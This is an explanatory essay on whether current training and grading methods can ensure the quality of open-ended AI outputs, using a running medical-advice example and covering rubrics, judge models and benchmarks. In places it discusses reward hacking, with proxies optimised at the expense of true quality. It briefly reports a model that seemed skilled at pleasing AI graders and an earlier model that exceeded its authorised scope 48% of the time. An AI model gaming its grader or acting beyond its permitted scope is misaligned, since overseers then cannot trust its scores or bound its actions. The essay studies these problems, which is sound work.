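# Can current machine learning ensure the quality of open-ended work?

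## Open-ended work, quality, and how models are trained and graded

A large language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly also code, spreadsheets and plans, by continuing whatever text it receives. Developers have become very good at improving these models' performance on problems whose answers a computer can check. But much of the work people want from the models has no answer key. A letter of advice, a market report, a short story, a research proposal or a code base that colleagues will have to maintain can be good in many different ways. This difference underlies the claim that today's methods of training and evaluation can make models highly capable at open-ended work but cannot reliably measure or enforce its quality.

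### Capability and quality

An *open-ended task* has many acceptable outputs and no procedure that settles whether a given output is good. Counting the prime numbers below 1,000 is not open-ended, because a reply only has to give the correct number, 168, and a program can check that.

Suppose a health charity wants a model to write 10,000 one-page answers a month to patients' questions. One man takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. A good answer has to say that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, so he should not take ibuprofen unless his doctor or pharmacist agrees. A program could perhaps check for that statement. But the page also has to suggest other painkillers he might ask about, describe the signs of bleeding that should send him to hospital, and leave out true information that is no use to him. It has to do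 this in words he will understand, without scaring him into stopping the warfarin. Two doctors could write quite different pages that are both good, and then disagree about whether a third page is good.

*Capability* means what a system can produce at least sometimes, and developers usually demonstrate it on tasks whose success they can check. *Quality* means how good the delivered outputs are for their purpose, on every count that matters, including the typical output and the worst one. The gap between the two is partly due to selection. Suppose a model writes an excellent page three times in ten. If it writes eight independent drafts, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The model is capable of excellent pages, but the patient benefits only if something picks an excellent draft from the eight. If the pick is random, his chance of getting one is still 30%.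 Picking the right answer is trivial for the prime-number question but is most of the difficulty for the page of advice.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each with a different signal. In *pretraining*, the model processes a huge body of existing text, and the training algorithm adjusts it to assign a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. In symbols, training minimises the average of −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The signal is the text itself, so nobody has to label anything. But the text includes both careful medical leaflets and quack forums, and the objective rewards good prediction of both, so a pretrained model can continue a sound page or a dangerous one.

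*Fine-tuning on examples* keeps the same objective and changes the text. Developers collect prompts paired with answers worth imitating, written by people or generated by a stronger model, and train on those. The charity might use a few thousand pages written by its own nurses. Such examples convey format, tone and a good deal of judgment, but not which departures from them are harmless and which are dangerous, because the model receives no grade on its own writing.

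*Reinforcement learning* supplies that grade. The model, which at this point goes by the name of *policy*, writes its own answers, receives a number for each (the reward), and the algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the number comes from people at one remove. As Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes the procedure, developers sample several answers to a prompt and have a person, or sometimes another model, choose the better one. On many such choices they train a *reward model*, whose job is to predict which output people prefer. The standard version gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* at

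1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

so that a lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected score, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes this as maximising E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, KL a measure of the drift from the starting model π_ref, and β the price of drifting.

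This method works in any domain where someone can say which of two answers is better, which is its great advantage over methods that need an answer key. But each choice carries very little information. If the charity's volunteers prefer one page to another, the label does not record whether they preferred it for its safer advice or its warmer tone. Wolfe notes that developers therefore lose fine control over the criteria, and that the reward model can learn to favor incidental features such as length and formatting.

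Reinforcement learning with exact checks still trains a model by trial and reward, but it replaces the reward model with an *exact check*, a mechanical test of whether an answer is correct. The check can be a proof checker, a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one), or a comparison with a known answer. It returns a pass or a fail, based on the rules of the task and on the tests or answer key that someone wrote. Wolfe attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to this method. A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned one, so developers can train for longer and on more data before the run goes wrong. But the method works only for tasks that have fixed rules, so the most dependable training signal is available only where quality is almost entirely a matter of correctness. As a result, models have advanced quickly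 in mathematics and code, while gains elsewhere have been less uniform.

### Graders where no exact check exists

A *grader* is any program or model that scores an output automatically, such as an exact check or a reward model. For open-ended text, researchers long relied on graders that counted how many short word sequences an output shared with a reference answer. A good page that differs from the reference scores badly on such a count, and Wolfe reports that these metrics tend to correlate poorly with human preferences.

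The common replacement is a *judge model*, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. It can choose between two pages or rate one page on a scale of 1 to 5, with or without an expert's answer for reference. Judge models are appealing because they are cheap and need only a new prompt for each new task. Wolfe writes that they agree closely with human preferences in many settings, despite known biases such as a preference for longer answers.

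A *rubric* makes the judge's instructions more specific. It is a list of weighted criteria for one task, and the grader marks each criterion as met or not met. For the warfarin question, the charity might write:

- advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist agrees (weight 5)
- describes the signs of bleeding that need urgent care (weight 4)
- leaves no medical term unexplained (weight 2)

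A page that gives the right advice in plain words but omits the signs of bleeding scores 7 out of 11, or 0.64. Wolfe points out that an exact check is the limiting case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program can settle. Even a long rubric doesn't reduce grading advice to arithmetic, because a judge model still has to determine whether the page describes the signs of bleeding, and someone has to have thought of everything that matters. A page could meet all three criteria and still leave the man too alarmed to take his warfarin. Experts don't always write the rubrics, either. In one set of medical and scientific experiments that Wolfe reviews, a language model wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria each, working from reference answers.

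Developers can use any grader to measure outputs, train the policy, or select among finished drafts. The simplest selection method is *best-of-n*, which generates *n* outputs and keeps the one that the grader scores highest. If *n* were eight, the charity would generate 80,000 drafts a month and send out 10,000. In both training and selection, the score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of the quality they want. Optimizing the proxy can raise the score without improving the quality, or while lowering it, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

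### What "ensuring quality" can mean

When the charity asks for a model that ensures quality, it might want any of three things, some much harder than others.

It might want to *measure* the quality of its pages. For this it needs a fair sample of them, doctors to read that sample, and perhaps a grader that agrees with the doctors closely enough to grade the rest.

If the goal is to *raise* quality on average, a fairly poor grader can be good enough, provided its errors are random, because random errors tend to average out over thousands of comparisons. Consistent errors remain, so if the grader always rates the longer page higher, more training will produce longer pages.

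Or the charity might want to *guarantee a minimum*, so that no patient receives a page below some floor. Neither a good average nor a sample with no dangerous pages guarantees this. Suppose doctors read 300 randomly chosen pages and find none dangerous. If one page in a hundred were dangerous, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95% confidence level, the charity can rule out only rates above roughly 1%, and a 1% rate would mean 100 dangerous pages a month.

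A minimum standard of quality is hard to ensure even when answers can be checked. One benchmark, AA-AnalystAgent, asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company's newest model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. This statistic is stricter and more useful than an average, and it means that at least one attempt went wrong on more than a third of the questions.

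The claim that current methods cannot ensure quality has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that no tools exist, because without a right answer there is nothing to measure or train against. The weak version is that tools exist but become unreliable once training or selection pushes outputs hard toward high scores. Taken literally, the strong version is difficult to defend, since preference training and judge models are tools, and a judge that agrees with people much more often than chance is measuring something. The weak version is more plausible but less definite, because it doesn't specify how hard outputs can be pushed before a given grader becomes unreliable, or how far quality then falls behind the score. Someone could also think that, under such optimization, the tools are too unreliable to guarantee a minimum quality but reliable enough to raise the average.

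### Mathematics and GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026

The contrast between two kinds of news has made the claim more persuasive. In mathematics, models have begun to score near the maximum on tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with checkable answers. In September, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, compared with 83.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly tell strong models apart.

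Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every deduction. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. The certification did not require anyone to judge the argument.

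It is still unclear whether the proof is good in the sense of teaching mathematicians something. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge does not yet understand all of it himself, and researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can follow. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard is "super excited" by the result but finds it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and notes that no human fully understands it yet. The exact check settled whether the theorem is true, but exposition remains an open-ended task, even in mathematics.

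The other news was OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, three days before Alpöge's announcement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims "a new quality bar" for complex professional work, with documents that "read less like AI" and writing with less filler. The page supports this largely with benchmark scores. For example, it reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional assignments, the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though IBTimes UK adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

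Many early users were less impressed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at launch that the company had more work to do on "making the models nice to work with". Zvi Mowshowitz, who includes the remark in his newsletter, thezvi, judged the model to have very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. It also seemed to him very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. His views and the reactions he collected are commentary. A team of 30 at the firm Every tried the model on their own coding, writing and design work, called it a real step back for writing, and reported that nobody who tried it had switched to it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes testers' complaints of unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and needlessly confusing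 summaries.

A fair amount of evidence points the other way. Several users Mowshowitz quotes were delighted with the model's work on hard mathematics, and a couple praised its prose. According to Keverenge, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed them, though he agreed that creative taste and ease of use needed more work. TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's figure of 78.1% success on especially difficult instructions, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. The reviewer's own trial, planning a week of dinners under a complicated set of constraints, also went well.

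None of this is a controlled comparison. The complaints come from self-selected users, some of whom may have had an older version, and they cannot show how common bad outputs are. Altman's remark deserves more weight because it runs against his company's interest, but a model can be tiresome to work with and still produce good pages. Still, the episode makes it hard to infer quality directly from benchmark scores. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already claimed substantial improvements in understanding what users intend. In one test behind that claim, the model never went beyond its authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards had done so 48% of the time. Whether a model left its permitted scope has a much more definite answer than whether it understood what someone wanted, and a model can get much better at staying within scope without getting better at understanding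 intent.

A more ordinary explanation is neglect. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that in January 2026 Altman attributed the earlier model's poor writing to the company having limited capacity and putting most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. If neglect were the full explanation, poor prose would reflect priorities, and the methods might be adequate. GPT-6.2 Astra fits this explanation less well, because OpenAI says it trained the model specifically to produce clearer documents. But priorities and methods are difficult to separate from outside, because a company is likely to put its effort where it can see progress, which is easiest where an exact check exists.

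## Why quality is harder to specify than capability

Developers can see progress more easily in mathematics than in advice partly because a claim about capability needs little evidence. To show that a model can prove a theorem, its developer needs only one proof, however many attempts failed. A claim about quality covers every output that someone will receive, including those nobody has read. Quality would be harder to establish than capability even if everyone agreed on what a good output was.

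### One success and ten thousand pages

If the charity's model writes a good page 30% of the time, ten tries will produce at least one good page 97% of the time, but the charity still needs a grader that can find it. Say that the grader passes 90% of good pages and 20% of bad ones, and that the charity generates drafts until one passes. Of every 100 drafts, 30 are good and 27 of those pass, while 70 are bad and 14 of those pass. So only 27 of the 41 passing pages, or 66%, are good. In general,

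P(good | passed) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f),

where *p* is the share of drafts that are good, *s* the share of good drafts that pass, and *f* the share of bad drafts that pass. The number of tries does not appear in the formula. Ten tries make it almost certain that something passes (99.5%), but the page that passes is no more likely to be good than if the first draft had passed. At 10,000 pages a month, patients would receive about 3,400 bad ones.

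A stricter grader would help, but for 99% of the delivered pages to be good, it could pass only about one in every 250 bad pages. If every page were graded twice and the errors of the two gradings were independent, 90% of the pages that passed both would be good. The share would be lower if, as is likely, the grader overlooked the same kinds of defect both times. When the model gets an unusual question right only 5% of the time, only 19% of the pages that the same grader accepts are good, so patients with the hardest questions receive the least reliable pages.

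Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in real code. They had models of different strengths write at least 50 solutions to each problem in two programming benchmarks, kept the solutions that passed the benchmarks' ordinary unit tests, and ran those through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models had a larger share of passing solutions that were wrong. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the researchers penalized each wrong solution, the best number of tries was often below ten, and zero for some weak models. The wrong solutions that passed the ordinary tests were also less readable than the correct ones.

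A proof checker removes this ceiling because *f* is zero, so repeated tries convert capability directly into correct output. Unit tests are less thorough, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes how they can pass wrong programs and fail right ones. The same study drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and for many problems, few of the answers were correct. The model can solve these problems, but anyone who lacks an answer key and takes its most common answer can miss the correct one.

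For some purposes, only the best output counts. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, calls his own field a "max-performance domain", since a researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed with an important result every few years. He contrasts this with a defender in soccer, who can lose a match with one mistake. A charity that advises patients is in the same position as the defender.

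### Which tasks are easy to train on

The calculation above assumed a grader with fixed, known error rates, but how accurate a grader developers can build depends on the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), Wei proposes that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he divides verifiability into five conditions. A mathematics problem with an answer key fully meets four of them, while a page of advice meets the conditions much less well.

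| Wei's condition | Mathematics problem with an answer key | Page of advice on warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes | On the main warning, but not on the whole page |
| Checking a solution takes seconds | Yes | A doctor needs minutes, and the effect on the patient may take weeks to appear |
| Checking many solutions at once is possible | Yes | Only with an automatic grader |
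| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | Uncertain |
| Ranking many solutions by how good they are is easy | No, an answer is right or wrong | Roughly, by comparing pages |

A judge model solves the problems of speed and scale, since it can read thousands of pages while a doctor reads one. Unlike an answer key, it can also give graded scores. The remaining problems are agreement and accuracy, which are connected because when doctors disagree about which of two pages is better, the model has no settled answer to match, and it is hard even to measure how often the model is wrong.

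Wei points out that checking work sometimes takes more effort than producing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but learning whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for competition problems and a good set of tests does for code. The charity could use a reliable database of drug interactions to check the ibuprofen warning quickly, but it's hard to think of a database that would show whether a page will frighten a man into stopping his tablets.

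The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what the new methods can learn. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says the training environment must let a model start again, make many attempts and receive a reward. Writing advice easily meets the first two requirements, because a model can write the same page a thousand times, but it lacks the reward. *Reward Engine* (2026) says that office tasks such as reconciling spreadsheets or drafting reports also come without a reward, and that constructing one is the harder problem.

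Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But he also notes that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions tend not to become popular, so the sample contains few tasks that could have counted against the law. The law is a plausible account of where progress will be fastest, but we can infer much less from it about how far slower and noisier training could go on other tasks.

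### Requirements and defects

The charity can list what the warfarin page must contain, but not everything that could be wrong with it. The page might give an unsafe dose of paracetamol, send the man to a helpline that closed last year, quote a true statistic that he is bound to misread, or answer a slightly different question from the one he asked. Whenever a doctor finds a new kind of defect, the charity can add a line to the rubric, but by then some patients may have received the page.

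The definition of a valid formal proof excludes every possible mistake in the deduction in advance. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, so even a mistake that no mathematician has made before will break a rule. Unit tests cover only the behaviour that a programmer thought to test, so wrong programs can pass them.

Lawyers and economists face the same difficulty with contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a perfect reward is routinely impossible to specify, for much the same reasons that contracts leave so much out. Nobody can foresee every situation, drafting terms for the foreseeable ones is expensive, and some terms would cost too much to enforce. A quality that designers can name but cannot turn into a usable reward is like an unenforceable term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend designing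 systems on the assumption that the reward will differ somewhat from what people want. Parties to a contract often leave it incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. The equivalent for the charity would be to treat its rubric as a draft that the doctors keep revising.

A single criterion, "contains nothing false, misleading or harmful", covers every defect, but it relies on the grader to recognise defects that nobody has described. The charity would still have to find out how well the grader does this. Delegating the judgment may be the best available option, since a competent doctor notices problems that no one warned her about, and a good judge model may notice many of them too. Unlisted defects therefore prevent anyone from writing quality down completely, but they don't necessarily prevent a grader from detecting bad work.

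Splitting the judgment into parts can at least make a grader's mistakes easier to find. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) recommends judging separately whether an output is valid, whether it completes the task and how well it presents the result, because a single verdict hides which of these went wrong. *Reward Engine* separates hard constraints from graded qualities and requires evidence for every verdict, such as the receipt "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". Requiring evidence works well for a figure in a spreadsheet, which a program can recompute, but less well for tone.

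### The qualities nobody rewards

An incomplete list of qualities would do little harm if training improved the listed ones and left the others unchanged. Economists have studied when this condition fails under the name "principal–agent problem", in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it cannot fully observe. AI researchers have adopted the framework, most recently in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

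Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying factory workers by the piece may raise output at the expense of quality. Paying teachers by test scores may lead them to drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of what the tests cover. In one version of the problem, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the usefulness of his advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the efficient contract contains no bonus for punctuality, assuming that the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured care and that the builder is content to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. He will divide his time however the homeowner asks if the fee is all he can earn. But if there is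 any bonus, however small, he loses money by spending time on care, so he spends none and the job is worthless.

The result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the builder's time. If effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this in their schools example, where teaching basic skills might take time away from higher-order thinking or make it easier to teach. We can't tell from the theory whether training a model to be accurate would make its pages less clear or help it to explain things.

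A policy also differs from a builder in that it draws no wage and takes no satisfaction in its work. The closest equivalent to a fixed fee would be giving every output the same reward, which would teach the policy nothing. The scarce resources are mostly space on the page and the reader's attention. Another of their results, that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, may carry over better. The charity could train one model intensively to check drug interactions and use a different one, trained with weaker incentives, to write the pages.

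A small example shows how a missing attribute lowers value. Suppose that a page has three qualities, coverage, accuracy and clarity, and that the policy can divide 300 units of effort among them. The value of the page is

√coverage + √accuracy + √clarity,

so each extra unit adds less than the one before. An even split gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, the highest possible value. If the grader rewards only coverage, training will move all 300 units there. The coverage term rises from 10 to 17.3, an improvement of 73% by the grader's measure, and the total value falls from 30 to 17.3. A grader that rewards coverage and accuracy does better, but leaves clarity at zero and the total at 24.5.

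The damage may not show at first. If the policy starts with 40 units on coverage and 130 each on accuracy and clarity, the page is worth 29.1. Moving 30 units each from accuracy and clarity to coverage raises the value to 30. Moving any more lowers the value, while the score keeps rising. Someone who checked quality only early in training would conclude that the grader worked.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that optimizes a proxy covering only some of the attributes people care about. More of any attribute is always better, but all of them draw on a shared, limited resource, and each has a floor below which it cannot go. They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase a rewarded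 attribute and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

The damage depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. In the example above it cannot fall below zero, and the page keeps a value of 17.3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level. Their result also requires, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns guarantee in many cases. The result is relevant to medical advice because a page can be worse than no page. A confidently wrong page might lead to bleeding in a patient who, without a reply, might have asked his pharmacist.

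A recommendation system illustrates the theorem. Its users benefit from ad revenue, which funds the system, and from good engagement, varied content and community well-being. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Total value rises, levels off and then falls, as it eventually does with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

These assumptions are strong, and two of them seem doubtful for language models. The shared limit may not constrain the model early in training, since a model that wastes half the page can become clearer and more accurate at the same time. The theorem also assumes that the system optimizes a fixed proxy without end, while developers stop training, penalise drift from the starting model and replace graders that go wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that relax the same assumptions. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard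 when nobody has listed them. The other is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever currently matters most, but this guarantees improvement only if the system changes things slowly compared with how often people step in, and doesn't waste resources. The theorem therefore gives good reason to distrust hard, prolonged training against one incomplete grader, but little reason to expect harm from a short run.

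### When a proxy is safe to optimize

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when, if ever, a designer can choose what a proxy omits so that raising the score never lowers the quality. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no policy has a higher average proxy score than another policy but a lower average true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but it can never score higher by doing a worse job. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen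 is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen.

Such safe simplifications disappear when a policy can act at random, as language models normally do. Suppose three kinds of page have true values of 10, 9 and 0, and a grader ranks them correctly but scores them 10, 1 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle kind has a true average of 9, but the grader gives it an average of 1. A policy that writes the best kind half the time and the worst kind half the time averages 5 on both measures. Training on this grader would therefore replace reliably good pages with a mixture of excellent and useless ones. To prevent this, the grader has to get the size of the differences between pages right, as well as their order.

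Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the possible policies include all such random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same score and is therefore useless. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help. With a finite number of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a perfect copy, but their proof constructs it using the true reward, which the designer lacked.

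Skalse and colleagues say this definition of hackability is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only error is giving a low score to an excellent policy that training would never find. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked, and they wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy separately before anyone relies on it.

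*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) offers a more forgiving definition. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Designers can sometimes meet this standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy corrected by its method is not hackable in this sense. The definition also lets the charity check whether training has made its pages worse, by having doctors read samples from the models before and after training without knowing which is which. Because the definition concerns averages, a policy could pass even if its most dangerous pages became more dangerous.

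### Readers and purposes

These theorems treat true quality as a single quantity that the designer fails to capture. That simplifies even a page of advice, because its quality depends on who reads it. A page that suits a worried man with a bad back would be poor for his pharmacist, who might want doses and references. If 60% of the charity's volunteers prefer a short page and 40% a full one, a reward model that gives each page one score will rank the short page higher, and a model trained hard on that score will write short pages for everybody. Describing the reader in the prompt solves part of this problem, but the charity may not know all the relevant details, such as how easily this man gets frightened.

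The choice of raters matters as well. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses the AI model R1, whose fiction is full of flashy phrases that impress at first glance but mean little. It suggests that people with minimal training probably rated the model's stories, and that the model learned superficial tricks that impressed them. This is a guess about the training, supported by examples rather than an experiment, but a comparison with people makes it more believable. A Kenyan writer quoted in the blog recalls learning to open every exam essay with a proverb and fill it with "wow words" because markers rewarded both.

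Some of these tricks would be fine once but grate when they recur every few sentences or in every story. How good a page is therefore depends partly on what else the reader has read. A grader that sees one page at a time cannot account for this, which is one reason a loss of variety can go unnoticed.

### The dispute over whether quality can be trained

Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, argued early on that open-ended questions need specially designed incentives. In a talk, he imagines someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery, with access to experts who care only about the score their answer receives. The person can't judge the advice by its results, which may take ten years to appear and be hard to interpret even then. She also can't check the experts' full reasoning, because they know much more than she does. Stuhlmüller proposes breaking the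 question into smaller ones that she can judge, such as which factors the most recent clinical trial mentions, and building up from there. He thought the problem was difficult but tractable.

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni is far more pessimistic. In Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, he distinguishes the objective intelligence needed for problems with clear solutions from the "subjective intelligence" needed for vague ones, such as how to live a good life. He argues that only the objective kind can be trained and validated. He grants that models write grammatical prose but finds everything they write dull, and notes that three very different writers recently reached similar conclusions. He thinks more computing power won't help, because no one can measure what is wrong and so no one can minimize it.

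People often recognise quality they can't define, and preference training was designed for this situation, since it doesn't require them to explain their choices. Mastroianni's own evidence supports this reply to his argument, because if several careful readers agree that a text is lifeless, their agreement is a kind of measurement, and developers could collect more of it. To defend his conclusion, he would have to show that such readers are too few or too slow to supply enough comparisons, or that a reward model cannot learn their judgments. Both are possible, but they are practical obstacles that don't follow from taste being hard to describe.

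Some experimental evidence supports the reply. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained on different mixtures of prompts, some with a grader that checks final answers and others with a reward model. One of its tests, AlpacaEval 2, uses a judge model to compare a model's replies to open-ended requests with a reference model's, correcting for length. With the answer-checking grader, models scored 29.9 after training on mathematics and 35.1 after training on questions from many subjects. Another model trained on 46 times as many of the broader questions scored only 30.3. With the reward model, scores rose as the prompts became more open-ended, from 34.3 for mathematics to 47.8 for the broader questions and 61.2 for ordinary chat requests.

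So a learned reward can teach a model something that an exact answer does not, at least according to a judge model's ratings. The results make it hard to argue that quality can't be trained. But the judge and the reward model may both reward qualities that patients don't value, so it is unclear how much of the gain the charity's patients would notice.

Another reply to the pessimists is that tests of capability are misspecified too, so quality is harder to specify only by degree. This reply has considerable merit. Stroebl and colleagues showed that the unit tests in popular benchmarks pass incorrect programs, and researchers have found serious faults in other coding benchmarks. Wei stopped using a well-known set of factual questions once the answer key was more likely than GPT-4 to be wrong when the two disagreed. Even for a formal proof, someone has to check that the theorem in the computer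 is the one mathematicians meant.

It is still much easier to tell whether a change has improved a test of capability than whether it has improved a rubric for quality. When someone corrects an error in an answer key, nearly everyone will agree that the test is better. A programmer who finds a bug that the tests missed can add a test for it. But when the charity revises its rubric to ask for more reassurance, one doctor may think the new pages are kinder and another that they play down the danger. It may take months of patients' experience to find out who was right, if anyone ever does.

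## Setting the standard: written criteria and expert judgments

The charity can score how good its pages are by listing what a page must do and checking each page against the list, or by asking doctors which of two pages is better without requiring reasons. A list lets everyone see the standard but omits whatever its authors forgot. Doctors comparing two pages can take into account everything they notice, although nobody else can see what that was if they don't explain their choice.

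### Writing a rubric

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 questions based on their own work, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. Every criterion had to test a single thing, contain all the information a grader would need, and be clear enough that most readers would agree on whether a response met it. No two criteria could penalise the same mistake, and each question's criteria together had to cover every aspect of a perfect response. Writers can follow all of these rules except the last, which is an ideal because no list can name every defect.

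The professionals gave each criterion a whole number of points between −10 and 10, excluding zero. They first chose one of six levels of severity, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level, which left less room for arbitrary differences between writers. Criteria with negative points describe things a good response would not contain, such as a discussion of an irrelevant tax rule. Independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

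Writers usually break these rules by being vague or by joining two requirements. "Gives appropriate safety advice" leaves the grader to decide what advice is appropriate, which the rubric should specify. "Explains the bleeding risk and says when to go to hospital" is specific enough, but if a page does only one of these, one grader will pass it and another will fail it. Writers can often improve a vague criterion by including the answer in it. For example, *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs a model that writes medical rubrics to require that a response cite creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as 0.9 mg/dL, not merely mention it.

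For the man on warfarin, the charity's doctors might expand their original three criteria into these:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells him not to take ibuprofen unless his doctor or pharmacist agrees | +10 |
| Tells him to keep taking his warfarin | +8 |
| Names at least two signs of serious bleeding, such as black stools or vomiting blood | +6 |
| Suggests that he ask about paracetamol | +4 |
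| Explains every medical term it uses | +2 |
| Recommends another anti-inflammatory drug, such as naproxen | −10 |
| Spends more than two sentences on how warfarin works | −2 |

A page's score is the points it collects divided by 30, the total of the positive points. A page that meets all five positive criteria but recommends naproxen, which also raises the risk of bleeding, scores 20/30, or 0.67. A page that only warns him off ibuprofen and tells him to continue his warfarin scores 18/30, or 0.60, although it is much safer. Adding up points lets small merits offset a dangerous mistake. The charity could avoid this by making some criteria vetoes, so that it rejects any page that recommends naproxen, whatever its total.

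### HealthBench

OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench applies the same method on a large scale. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that a model must answer, and 48,562 criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed the benchmark with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The conversations cover seven themes, such as emergencies, questions that lack important details, and advice for places with few medical resources. Each criterion tests one of five aspects of a response: accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication, or how well it follows instructions.

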